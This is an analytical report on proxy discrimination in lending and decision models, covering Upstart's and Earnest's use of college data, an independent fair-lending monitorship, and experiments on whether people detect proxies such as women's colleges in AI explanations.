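The four-fifths threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it applies to the outcome of a selection process, not to a single variable. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, also point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it often flags the wrong practices and misses others.

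*Now You See Me Now You Don't* suggests choosing B based on how strongly variables that lenders and regulators already accept, such as credit scores, reveal group membership. This would make reviews more consistent, but it would build past decisions into the standard. The choice of B can determine whether a variable counts as a proxy. In California census data, people whose race was recorded as "some other race" made up 11.7% of the population and, allowing for sampling error, at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. With B set at 3, the threshold was 28%, so education counted as a proxy for that group. With B at 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and education would not have counted.

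## College data in lending: Upstart and Earnest

The online lenders Upstart and Earnest scored loan applicants partly on the college they had attended, a variable that may indicate race as well as future income.

### Why lenders look beyond the credit file

Credit scores rely mainly on past borrowing, so people who have never borrowed often have no score, and many lenders turn them down for that reason. In 2017 the CFPB estimated that 26 million Americans had no credit record and that another 19 million had records too short or too old to score, although it later cut the first figure sharply. Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than white or Asian Americans to lack a score, according to the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. The firm also notes that many people without scores may be good credit risks. Lenders argue that alternative data, such as rent payments, bank-account records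 and education, can help identify the ones who are.

The strongest figures on approvals and prices come from Upstart, which compared its own model with one it had built to imitate a traditional lender's. In results that the CFPB published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants and charged interest rates 16% lower on average. It approved people with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, about twice as often. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested. The CFPB did not repeat the analysis, and a real lender's model might have done better than Upstart's imitation.

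Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the gap between groups shrank. Suppose the traditional model had an adverse impact ratio of 0.80 for Black applicants. The new ratio would depend on which group gained more:

Black approvals up 23%, white approvals up 29%: 0.80 × 1.23 / 1.29 = 0.76

Black approvals up 29%, white approvals up 23%: 0.80 × 1.29 / 1.23 = 0.84

Upstart could therefore have approved many more Black applicants while leaving the ratio almost unchanged.

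A borrower's bank deposits and withdrawals are more directly linked to repayment than the borrower's college is. For *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), the research organization FinRegLab tested records of these transactions from six nonbank financial companies. The records helped predict which borrowers would fall behind, even among borrowers of the same likely race or sex. FinRegLab concluded that the records had predictive value of their own and weren't acting as proxies for race or sex.

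Part of that value could still have come from race or sex. The result also provides little evidence about education, which FinRegLab did not test in that study.

### Eight groups of colleges

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014 and now makes credit decisions for several banks. Its model combined ordinary credit records with an applicant's job, degree and college. In 2017 the CFPB told the company in a "no-action letter" that it had no present intention of bringing a fair lending case over the model.

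The first public test came from an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), it looked for lenders that advertised their use of education data and requested prices from them. On Upstart's website, it posed as a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. It changed the college and kept the job, income and savings the same. Over five years, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid at least $1,724 more than the NYU graduate.

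Upstart replied that the Center had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months using one person's credit report. Upstart claimed that changes in that report and in its model explained about half of the price differences. The Center answered that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period it used. Upstart also pointed out that its model had more than 1,500 variables, so no two real applicants would match on all of them.

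That last reply misses the purpose of the comparison. Because real applicants differ in many ways, the Center had to hold everything else constant to see how the college affected the price. If Upstart was right about the other changes, about half the gap remained, or roughly $1,750 for the Howard graduate.

Still, a few pairs of colleges can't show how the model treated Black applicants as a whole. Upstart noted that the Howard graduate got a better rate than about half of the 26 hypothetical applicants. How much that supports Upstart's case depends on which other colleges the Center tested.

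The Center's comparison of two Wells Fargo student loans is weaker. The Center averaged the range of rates the bank advertised for each loan and calculated that a community college student would pay $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year college. But the ranges overlapped, so the averages don't show what the bank would have charged any particular pair of students.

Outsiders learned how Upstart used colleges only after Democratic senators questioned the company. Upstart told them it sorted colleges into eight groups by the average admission test scores of incoming students. *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, the U.S. Senate review that followed in 2020, lists 999 colleges in the lowest group and 7 in the highest. The senators objected that Upstart was judging applicants by the scores of other people at their college, and that minority students more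 often attend colleges with low average scores.

The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, complained to Upstart that over 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half of its rankings. But the groups in those rankings varied greatly in size. By the senators' figures, the bottom four contained 2,548 of 2,903 colleges, or 88%. If "bottom half" meant those four groups, historically Black colleges were only slightly more likely than other colleges to be there. They may have been concentrated in the lowest group, but the 95% figure doesn't show whether they were.

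Upstart's own publicity led the Center to suspect the variable, and the Center confirmed its effect by comparing applicants about six years after the platform launched. It didn't need access to the model because anyone could change the college on Upstart's website and see a new price. A variable that an applicant can't enter on a form, such as a pattern in past spending, would be much harder to test this way.

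### Do colleges measure earning power?

In 2020 Upstart stopped grouping colleges by test scores and began grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. Upstart would treat a college in the first set whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college in the second set whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above the average for their set. More than 400 colleges qualified for the adjustment. Many Hispanic-serving institutions presumably did not, because the federal definition requires only 25% Hispanic enrollment.

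Lenders have a reasonable case for using such data. Many recent graduates have hardly borrowed before, and their first salary may be a poor guide to what they will earn over the life of a loan. The later earnings of people who took the same course can provide some of the missing information. Climb Credit, which lends for career training and also answered the senators, checks a program's graduation rates, job placements and salaries before working with it, then compares each applicant's expected income with their debts. Someone with no credit history and a place in a good program could therefore get a loan that a traditional lender would refuse.

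The Student Borrower Protection Center cites research finding that a college's selectivity has only a "slight effect, if any at all" on earnings. But if selective colleges admit people who would have earned more anyway, a borrower's college still helps a lender predict income, even if it didn't cause the higher earnings.

The case is weaker for refinancing, the loan in the Center's comparison. People who refinance already have student loans and often a job, so a lender can look at the applicants' own pay and repayment records. Test scores are also an indirect measure of earning power, since students take the tests before college. Graduates' income is closer to what lenders say they want to measure. The input accountability test would check whether the college groups still differed by race among people with the same earning power.

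Income data can also reflect discrimination. If employers underpay Black graduates, average income will be lower at colleges where most students are Black. Upstart's adjustment removes the average gap between the two sets of colleges, including any part that reflects a real difference in ability to repay. Upstart accepted that possible loss of accuracy for this variable but later resisted a similar tradeoff for the model as a whole.

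### What the monitor tested

In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm published its first test results in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) and later reports under the same title in 2022 and 2024. It tested the model only after Upstart had dropped the admission test scores, so its results can't settle whether the original college groups were a proxy for race.

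The variables Upstart listed for the monitor included the income of graduates from the applicant's college, the applicant's highest level of education, the year of their latest degree, and whether they were attending a coding course that Upstart had reviewed. Relman Colfax checked that the list named no protected attribute but otherwise drew no conclusions from reading it. The analysts ran the race tests without fully knowing what the variables were called. The review was therefore statistical and involved almost no human judgment about individual variables.

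The analysts trained separate models to predict a protected attribute from all of Upstart's variables together. They gave each model an F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of group members it identifies. A perfect model scores 1. For comparison, they scored random guesses based only on each group's size.

| Attribute | Random guesses | Linear model | Random forest |
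|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

*F1 scores. A random forest combines many decision trees.*

For race, Relman Colfax judged the improvement over guessing too small to matter. Every variable scored below 0.1 on a measure of how much it reveals about race, under the monitor's warning level of 0.3. The analysts also merged overlapping variables into weighted sums, and had to remove about 200 of these sums before the predictions were no better than guesses. Whatever the data revealed about race was therefore spread across many variables, like the weak clues in the earlier calculation.

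The race labels came from BISG, which estimates race from surname and address. Mistakes in those labels could lower the models' scores, so Upstart's variables may predict applicants' actual race better than the table shows.

The result for sex was similar, although the improvement over guessing was larger. Relman Colfax again found no single variable above its warning level and concluded that none was likely to be a proxy for sex.

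Age was different because several variables, including the year of the latest degree, strongly predicted whether a borrower was 62 or older. The analysts retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without these variables. Removing them made predictions slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant in at least one group. Relman Colfax concluded that the variables were not solely proxies for age.

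The firm defines a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its link to a protected attribute. A small effect within age groups can rule out "solely" but not "largely". In the earlier table of default rates, one variable made a difference of 1 percentage point within each group, but 76% of its overall difference still came from group membership. With enough borrowers, that variable would have passed the monitor's test.

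Credit law treats age more leniently than race and lets lenders consider age when this helps older applicants. In the monitor's 2021 results, applicants aged 62 or over were approved at a higher rate than younger ones. Relman Colfax still advised Upstart to limit how far back graduation years could go, so that the model would receive the same value for everyone who graduated before a certain year. Upstart agreed. Anyone reading the variable list could have guessed that graduation year reveals age, but the statistical test was needed to show that the variable also predicted repayment among people of similar age.

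None of these tests could show how Upstart's model combined variables. Two variables that were harmless separately might have formed a proxy together, as the two coins did. Relman Colfax reported no evidence of close proxies but, because of this limit, did not rule them out.

### A racial gap without an identified proxy

Although no single variable looked like a proxy for race, Upstart approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's warning level, in early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. The public reports don't give the exact figures. Upstart also approved women somewhat less often than men, but the ratio for women stayed above 0.90.

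Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced higher prices, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold. The parties' joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), overstates this result by describing it as a finding of no pricing disparities.

Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor also found that such gaps are common in credit models. Most of Upstart's variables were ordinary credit records, so the gap may not have come from education data.

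### The dispute over fairer models

Relman Colfax next searched for a less discriminatory alternative by retraining the model with many combinations of variables and settings. It focused on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4, which both narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. Model 4 also brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
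|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model predicts repayment perfectly, which it does not, so the real losses might be smaller.

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much extra error was acceptable. Upstart's error score had a standard error of about 10 points, meaning it would typically vary by that much from one sample of loans to another. Relman Colfax therefore accepted any alternative within 10 points of the existing model, which allowed Model 2 but not Model 4. It supported this standard with an experiment in which a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The experiment was imperfect because the analysts used some of the later data to choose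 the fairer model's variables.

Upstart instead compared two models on the same loans and measured the difference between them, which cancels out much of the random variation, as in the insurance audits described earlier. With the same correlation between errors as in that example, 0.98, the difference would have a standard error of only 2 points:

Model 2's extra error: 4.8 / 2 = 2.4 standard errors

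A difference that looks like noise under the monitor's method could therefore be real, and Upstart has the better argument on that point. But Relman Colfax's main claim was that a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business, and Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at predicting default. Its extra error evidently came from predicting who would repay early, which also affects investors' returns. Upstart argued that its investors were highly sensitive to accuracy.

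Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor, Relman Colfax, never formally recommended Model 2. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 warning level, but rejected the monitor's standard for judging alternative models. It offered its own method of finding fairer models, which Relman Colfax did not verify. The two sides still disagreed when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, and that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

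### Earnest and the college default rate

Earnest used the cohort default rate, a variable that regulators had been criticizing for years. The US Department of Education publishes this rate for each college, and it measures how often the college's former students default on their loans. In 2007 New York's attorney general compared lenders' use of the rate to redlining. The CFPB warned in 2012 that using the rate could reduce minority students' access to credit. In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, found that Sallie Mae had broken federal credit law by using it to price student loans.

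Earnest launched its refinancing loan the next year with the default rate in its scoring model. People chose the model's variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. No AI system had proposed the default rate. The state alleged that its use made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which led to fewer approvals and worse terms. The settlement does not give the size of the gap.

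Like graduates' income, the default rate is plausibly linked to repayment. It is arguably a more direct measure, since it is based on whether earlier students repaid. But it also counts people who dropped out, and their record may be little help in predicting whether a graduate with a steady job will repay a refinanced loan.

The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required written certification to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met Earnest's fair lending rules, which should have prompted a review. According to the state, the officer never received any such certification. Other allegations were that staff who could override the model made inconsistent decisions and that, until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card.

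Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million. It must test its lending models every year, keep records of their variables and results, and set up a team to oversee them. It cannot use the default rate or a college's rank in any model, and it must drop the green-card rule. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court tested the evidence. The state relied on its own consumer protection law as well as federal credit law, so the federal rule change of 2026 may not prevent similar cases.

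Earnest stopped using the default rate on September 13, 2017, about two years after the loan's launch and eight years before the settlement. The settlement doesn't identify who first objected to the variable or why the company dropped it. A reviewer who knew about the Sallie Mae case could have recognized the problem in 2015 by reading the variable list, without any statistics.

Rejected applicants had much less chance of noticing. Cherry learned from Amoco's letter that her area had counted against her. At Earnest, the state alleged that staff chose the reasons for a rejection from a drop-down menu that at times left out some education variables, and that they picked another reason when the right one was missing. An applicant who was denied a loan because of their college could have received a letter that gave a different reason.

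## An experiment with women's colleges as a proxy for gender

A women's college should be one of the easier proxies to notice, because its link to gender is public knowledge. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would notice this proxy in a loan model and whether noticing it would change their decisions. Their experiment appears to be the closest published test of whether people can catch a proxy.

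### A loan model built to disadvantage women

The researchers started with about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, an online lending platform, and sorted them by whether the borrower had repaid on time or late. The data didn't record gender, so the researchers assigned each borrower a made-up one, such that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time.

They then assigned each borrower a college based on the invented gender. Some were women's colleges and the rest were coeducational, most with fairly balanced enrollment. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so prestige gave participants little reason to prefer one. Because the researchers assigned colleges by gender alone, a college could predict repayment only through gender, which meets even the Federal Reserve's narrow definition of a proxy. The proxy was also strong, since each women's college had a correlation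 of at least 0.27 with gender, while no other numerical variable had one above 0.014.

One version of the model used gender and another used college. Both added up a weighted contribution from each variable to predict whether a loan would be repaid on time, and they were right about 65% of the time on the original loans. Each explanation was a bar chart of these contributions, with blue bars for those that moved the prediction toward on-time repayment and red bars for those that moved it toward late repayment.

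### Ten applicants, a warning and ten more

The 350 participants were Americans recruited online, not lending professionals. Each judged ten applicants, one at a time. Each profile listed the size and purpose of the loan and the applicant's occupation, employment status and state. It also gave either the applicant's gender or their college, but never both. Participants saw the model's prediction and then made their own on a five-point scale, from "definitely late" to "definitely complete". The researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model.

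In every set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67.

After the first ten applicants, participants answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether the model was fair across genders. The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Participants who had seen colleges also either read that models can discriminate through proxies, with ZIP codes and race as the example, or saw a chart of how strongly each college was linked to gender. Everyone then judged ten more applicants and answered the survey again.

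| Profile showed | Warning covered | Participants without explanations | Participants with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | The model's bias | 51 | 68 |
| College | The model's bias | 45 | 69 |
| College | The bias and each college's link to gender | 48 | 69 |

Goyal and colleagues asked participants to rate the model's fairness from 1 to 5 and let them tick unfairness between genders as a reason for disagreeing with it. The researchers also calculated accuracy, the acceptance rates for men and women, and the adverse impact ratio from participants' decisions. They did not mention fairness until after the first ten decisions, so those decisions show what people do without a prompt to look for bias.

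### Explanations exposed gender but not the college

The table compares people who saw explanations with people who didn't, before any warning.

| Effect of explanations | Gender shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating | **−0.89** | +0.11 |
| Women accepted | **−13 points** | **−7 points** |
| Men accepted | −4 points | 0 points |
| Adverse impact ratio | **−0.13** | **−0.10** |

*Bold marks statistically significant effects.*

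Seeing the chart made people rate the model as much less fair when gender was one of the bars, but made no significant difference when college was. The two effects differ by about five standard errors, so the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance.

In both cases, though, explanations made people accept fewer women. With five women in each set, a 7-point drop means about one fewer woman accepted for every three participants. So people who recognized the bias still moved toward the model's decisions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalize a prediction instead of questioning it. They cite a similar 2023 finding by Wang, Liang and Yin that explanations led people to make less fair decisions about rental housing, even after the AI's advice was gone.

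Participants' written comments support this. Without explanations, people relied on their own ideas about colleges, and one wrote that they had "never heard of Kenyon College". With explanations, some took a red bar in the chart as evidence about the college itself. The chart gave one participant a reason to trust the proxy, and they wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings.

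Explanations also made decisions more accurate, by 4 points when profiles showed gender and 2 points when they showed colleges. This is probably because women in the data the researchers built were more likely to repay late, so anyone who copied the model's bias would seem more accurate. A lender that judged its reviewers by accuracy could reward them for leaving a proxy in place, just as an AI system can be rewarded with a better validation score for proposing one.

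Participants treated men and women more equally than the model did, with or without explanations. But this doesn't show that they noticed the bias, because someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would have done the same.

People with more general trust in AI rated the model as fairer when it used college, which hid the bias, but trust made no significant difference to the ratings when gender was visible. Men and women did not differ significantly in how fair they thought the model was.

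### What changed after the warning

The next table shows how each group's answers changed between the first ten applicants and the second ten.

| Profile showed | Explanations | Warning covered | Fairness rating | Women accepted | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Bias | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Gender | Yes | Bias | −0.01 | **+8 points** | +0.09 |
| College | No | Bias | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
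| College | No | Bias and college link | **−0.42** | +8 points | +0.06 |
| College | Yes | Bias | **−0.43** | **+7 points** | **+0.10** |
| College | Yes | Bias and college link | **−0.66** | **+10 points** | **+0.16** |

*Bold marks statistically significant changes.*

Without explanations, people who were told about the bias and the college link rated the model as less fair, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 16 percentage points. But their decisions did not become significantly fairer. With explanations, the same warning raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.16. Even the general warning about proxies, which did not mention colleges, raised it by 0.10.

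Goyal and colleagues infer that people need the warning and the chart together, because the warning alone doesn't show how the model used the college in a particular case. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. A significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in another do not establish that the changes differ. The two increases after the full warning were 0.16 and 0.06, with standard errors of 0.035 and 0.051:

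Difference: 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

Standard error of the difference: √(0.035² + 0.051²) = 0.062

The difference is 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The groups without explanations were also smaller, which made a real improvement harder to detect.

The people with explanations also had more room to improve, since the charts had already made their decisions less fair. After the full warning, their adverse impact ratio was only 0.03 higher than that of people who had seen neither a chart nor a warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warning seems mainly to have undone the harm the explanations caused.

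The first survey and ten rounds of practice may have caused some of the improvement. The survey had already asked whether the model was fair across genders and which variables might have caused bias, and it listed college as one of the options. Every group then got some kind of warning, so the experiment could not measure how much people would have changed without one.

The lower fairness ratings after the warning are also poor evidence of detection, because the researchers had just told participants that the model failed a fairness test. The participants' comments are better evidence. After the general warning, one participant thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating. Others knew that a college could indicate gender but couldn't remember which colleges were coeducational. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating,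 "it probably has a good reason to."

### From ten loan decisions to a review of variables

Goyal and colleagues report neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. They could have calculated both, because they asked participants to tick which variables might have led to gender bias, and the list included college, loan amount, occupation and state. However, they don't report the answers. No participant judged an unbiased model either, so we can't use the fairness ratings to distinguish people who spotted a problem from people who would distrust any model.

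The participants were also judging applicants, not variables as a reviewer would, and at first had no reason to look for bias. When the profile showed only a college, they could find the bias only if they knew which colleges were for women and connected that with the bars. A bank's reviewer would look for proxies from the start and could quickly look up Bryn Mawr.

On the other hand, a reviewer might have 200 variables to check instead of six, and few would have a link to gender as strong or as widely known as that of a women's college. The experiment also included no combined proxies.

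The results are therefore good evidence that a chart of each variable's contribution does little to reveal a proxy to people who aren't looking for one. The formal argument in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* also supports this. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often a trained reviewer would catch the college on a list. Experiments on recruiters, bankers and doctors provide some evidence about professionals.

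### Judging criminal-risk variables by name

An older set of surveys more closely resembles the task of reading a list of variables. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports what 576 Americans said in September and October 2017 about ten variables from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail. For each variable, they saw its name and a sample question, such as "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?"

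They rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was to use the variable. They also rated whether it had eight properties:

- it can be assessed reliably
- it is relevant to the decision
- it is private
- a person can change it by choice
- it can cause someone to break the terms of their bail
- using it can create a vicious cycle
- using it can harm legally protected groups
- belonging to a protected group can cause it

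The last two come closest to asking whether a variable is a proxy. The table gives the fairness ratings from 196 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The other 380 participants, who were more representative of the US population, ranked the variables similarly but agreed with each other less.

| Variable | Average fairness rating | Share who called it unfair |
|---|---|---|
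| Current charges | 6.38 | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 29% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 44% |
| Attitudes toward crime | 3.63 | 51% |
| Neighborhood safety | 3.14 | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 70% |
| Education and behavior at school | 2.70 | 71% |

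Participants agreed least about the two properties related to discrimination. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0, where answers are spread evenly over the options, to 1, where everyone gives the same answer. Agreement on both properties was below 0.2 for every variable. For example, a question scores 0.14 if 44% of people say no, 46% say yes and 10% are neutral.

The surveys didn't check answers against data, so they can't give a hit rate either. But if people split nearly evenly on whether a variable depends on group membership, many of them must be wrong, whichever answer is right. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. Participants were asked whether the variable "can be caused by" belonging to a protected group, and the examples of such groups included race, age and disability, so someone could reasonably say yes to almost every variable on the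 list. A variable can also be a proxy without being caused by group membership, as when the two share a common cause.

A further result suggests that many people wouldn't reject a variable even if they thought it depended on group membership. The researchers estimated how each property affected the odds that a participant would call a variable fair, holding the other ratings constant. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds by 2.47. Each extra point for "caused by group membership" multiplied them by 1.03, and each point for harm to protected groups by 0.95, but neither effect was statistically significant. Concern about discrimination may still have influenced people through other ratings, such as the one for vicious cycles, where each point multiplied the odds by 0.84.

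Most participants rejected neighborhood safety, a plausible proxy for race, but perhaps mainly because it seemed irrelevant to bail. Bank reviewers who ask whether a variable has an intuitive link to repayment are making a similar judgment. Participants were also somewhat more likely to approve of variables that people can choose to change, some of which are easy to game.

### Gendered words in short biographies

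When people do reject a model because of the variables it uses, their judgment may have little to do with how it treats each group. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl showed this in an experiment with 600 lay people, reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022; final version 2024). Participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI model.

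The researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies, one of words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other of words that predict gender. Some of the gender-predicting words, such as "husband" and "she", refer to gender openly, while others, such as "dance" and "engineering", are closer to hidden proxies. One group of participants saw the first model's most important words highlighted, another saw the second model's, and a third saw no highlighting.

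The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same recommendations, so on these biographies the models did not differ in how they treated men and women. Eight of the 14 recommendations were right. The six mistakes all followed stereotypes. Both models labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

Participants nevertheless gave the model that used job-related words an average fairness score of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for the model that used gendered words. They evidently judged the models by their words rather than their results. A reviewer who approved the first model because its words looked relevant would have approved the same mistakes about women.

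People were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw job-related ones, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* But they overrode correct recommendations as well as mistaken ones. Accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no significant differences.

Even so, highlighting gendered words reduced the gap in errors between men and women. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers and 22% of the men, a gap of 19.3 points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting made people counter or follow stereotypes without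 making them better at finding the AI's mistakes.

This differs from the women's-college experiment, where showing gender in the chart made decisions less fair. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. People may see a highlighted "she" in a biography as obviously irrelevant to whether someone is a professor, but read a red bar next to "female" on a loan profile as a measured risk. Schoeffer and colleagues did not report separate results for explicit references to gender and subtler words such as "dance", so their experiment can't show whether people would have objected to the subtler words alone.

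### Later studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the women's-college experiment by December 2026. The closest later studies test biases that participants could see.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people, most of them not experts, a loan model that openly used the applicant's sex. One example paired a man and a woman who were identical in every other variable but received opposite decisions. The researchers compared several ways of displaying explanations. People understood the model better when the display explicitly stated each variable's effect. Those who understood the model better tended to see more bias in it and trust it less.

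The study also tested a fairer version of the model, which the women's-college experiment did not. Participants trusted the fairer version more, so they weren't simply suspicious of every model. This supports the finding that explanations expose open gender bias. But participants only gave their opinions and didn't decide who should get a loan, so the study can't show whether clearer displays would also have led them to copy the bias.

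*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), a small study of parole decisions, tested a different kind of explanation, a chart of the AI's measured ethnic bias. Each of 48 lay people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation and 32 with both a recommendation and a bias chart. The researchers generated the bias figures at random and balanced the recommendations across groups. For each participant, they measured the gap between how often the person denied parole to Black and white candidates, regardless of which group was denied more often, and did the same for men and women. The average gaps were smallest with the chart, and the researchers concluded that it made people fairer.

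The different numbers of decisions undermine that conclusion. Someone who tossed a coin for each candidate would rarely deny parole to exactly the same share of both groups, and the gap due to chance tends to be larger with fewer decisions.

| | Decisions | Race gap | Sex gap | Average gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
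| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

*Gaps in percentage points.*

The race gaps are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers made no significant difference when they simulated the design beforehand, but the table suggests that the unequal numbers could account for nearly all of the apparent improvement. The profiles also stated each candidate's race and sex, so participants had no hidden proxy to find.

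## Recruiters, bankers and doctors overseeing biased recommendations

The people who judged loans in the women's-college experiment were not professional lenders. Professionals know their field better and have more reason to know what the law forbids, so they might be harder to mislead. Two large experiments gave professionals biased recommendations, one in hiring and lending and the other in hospital medicine.

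### Choosing applicants with a fair or a discriminatory system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service.

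The job and loan applicants were real people. In February 2023, 528 members of the public spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay after an imaginary investment turned it into 300 points. The recruiters chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants, and the researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

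About a third of the professionals chose without AI help, and the rest saw recommendations from one of two AI systems trained on the applicants' results. The discriminatory system used gender, nationality, age, education, income and a score from a short questionnaire. It strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans. The fair system used the same information except gender and nationality.

The researchers first tried software that adjusts training data to reduce bias, but it could not protect both attributes at once, so they deleted the two columns. "Fair" is a generous label for this approach, known as fairness through unawareness, because income or education could still have acted as a proxy for either attribute.

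The researchers did not hide the difference between the systems. They told one group that their system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that relying on the fair system ensured that they would not. Each professional also saw what the system valued and how it graded every characteristic, as in this example from the discriminatory system:

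| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | + + | Female | − − |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | + + | High | + + |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| Overall | | + | | − |

Applicant B visibly loses marks for being a woman and for being Italian.

### How often the professionals followed the advice

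Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin would have agreed with the system 50% of the time. A group in which one person in ten always obeyed and the rest tossed coins would get the same result:

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%

The professionals followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC presents this as a sign that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. That conclusion may be true, but equal reliance is weak evidence for it because the professionals hardly relied on either system.

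Their choices also performed worse than the systems' recommendations would have. The table gives the average result per chosen applicant, in correct sums for recruiters and points repaid for bankers.

| | Professionals' choices | System's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters, fair system | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Recruiters, discriminatory system | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Bankers, fair system | 107.2 | 114.9 |
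| Bankers, discriminatory system | 109.8 | 119.8 |

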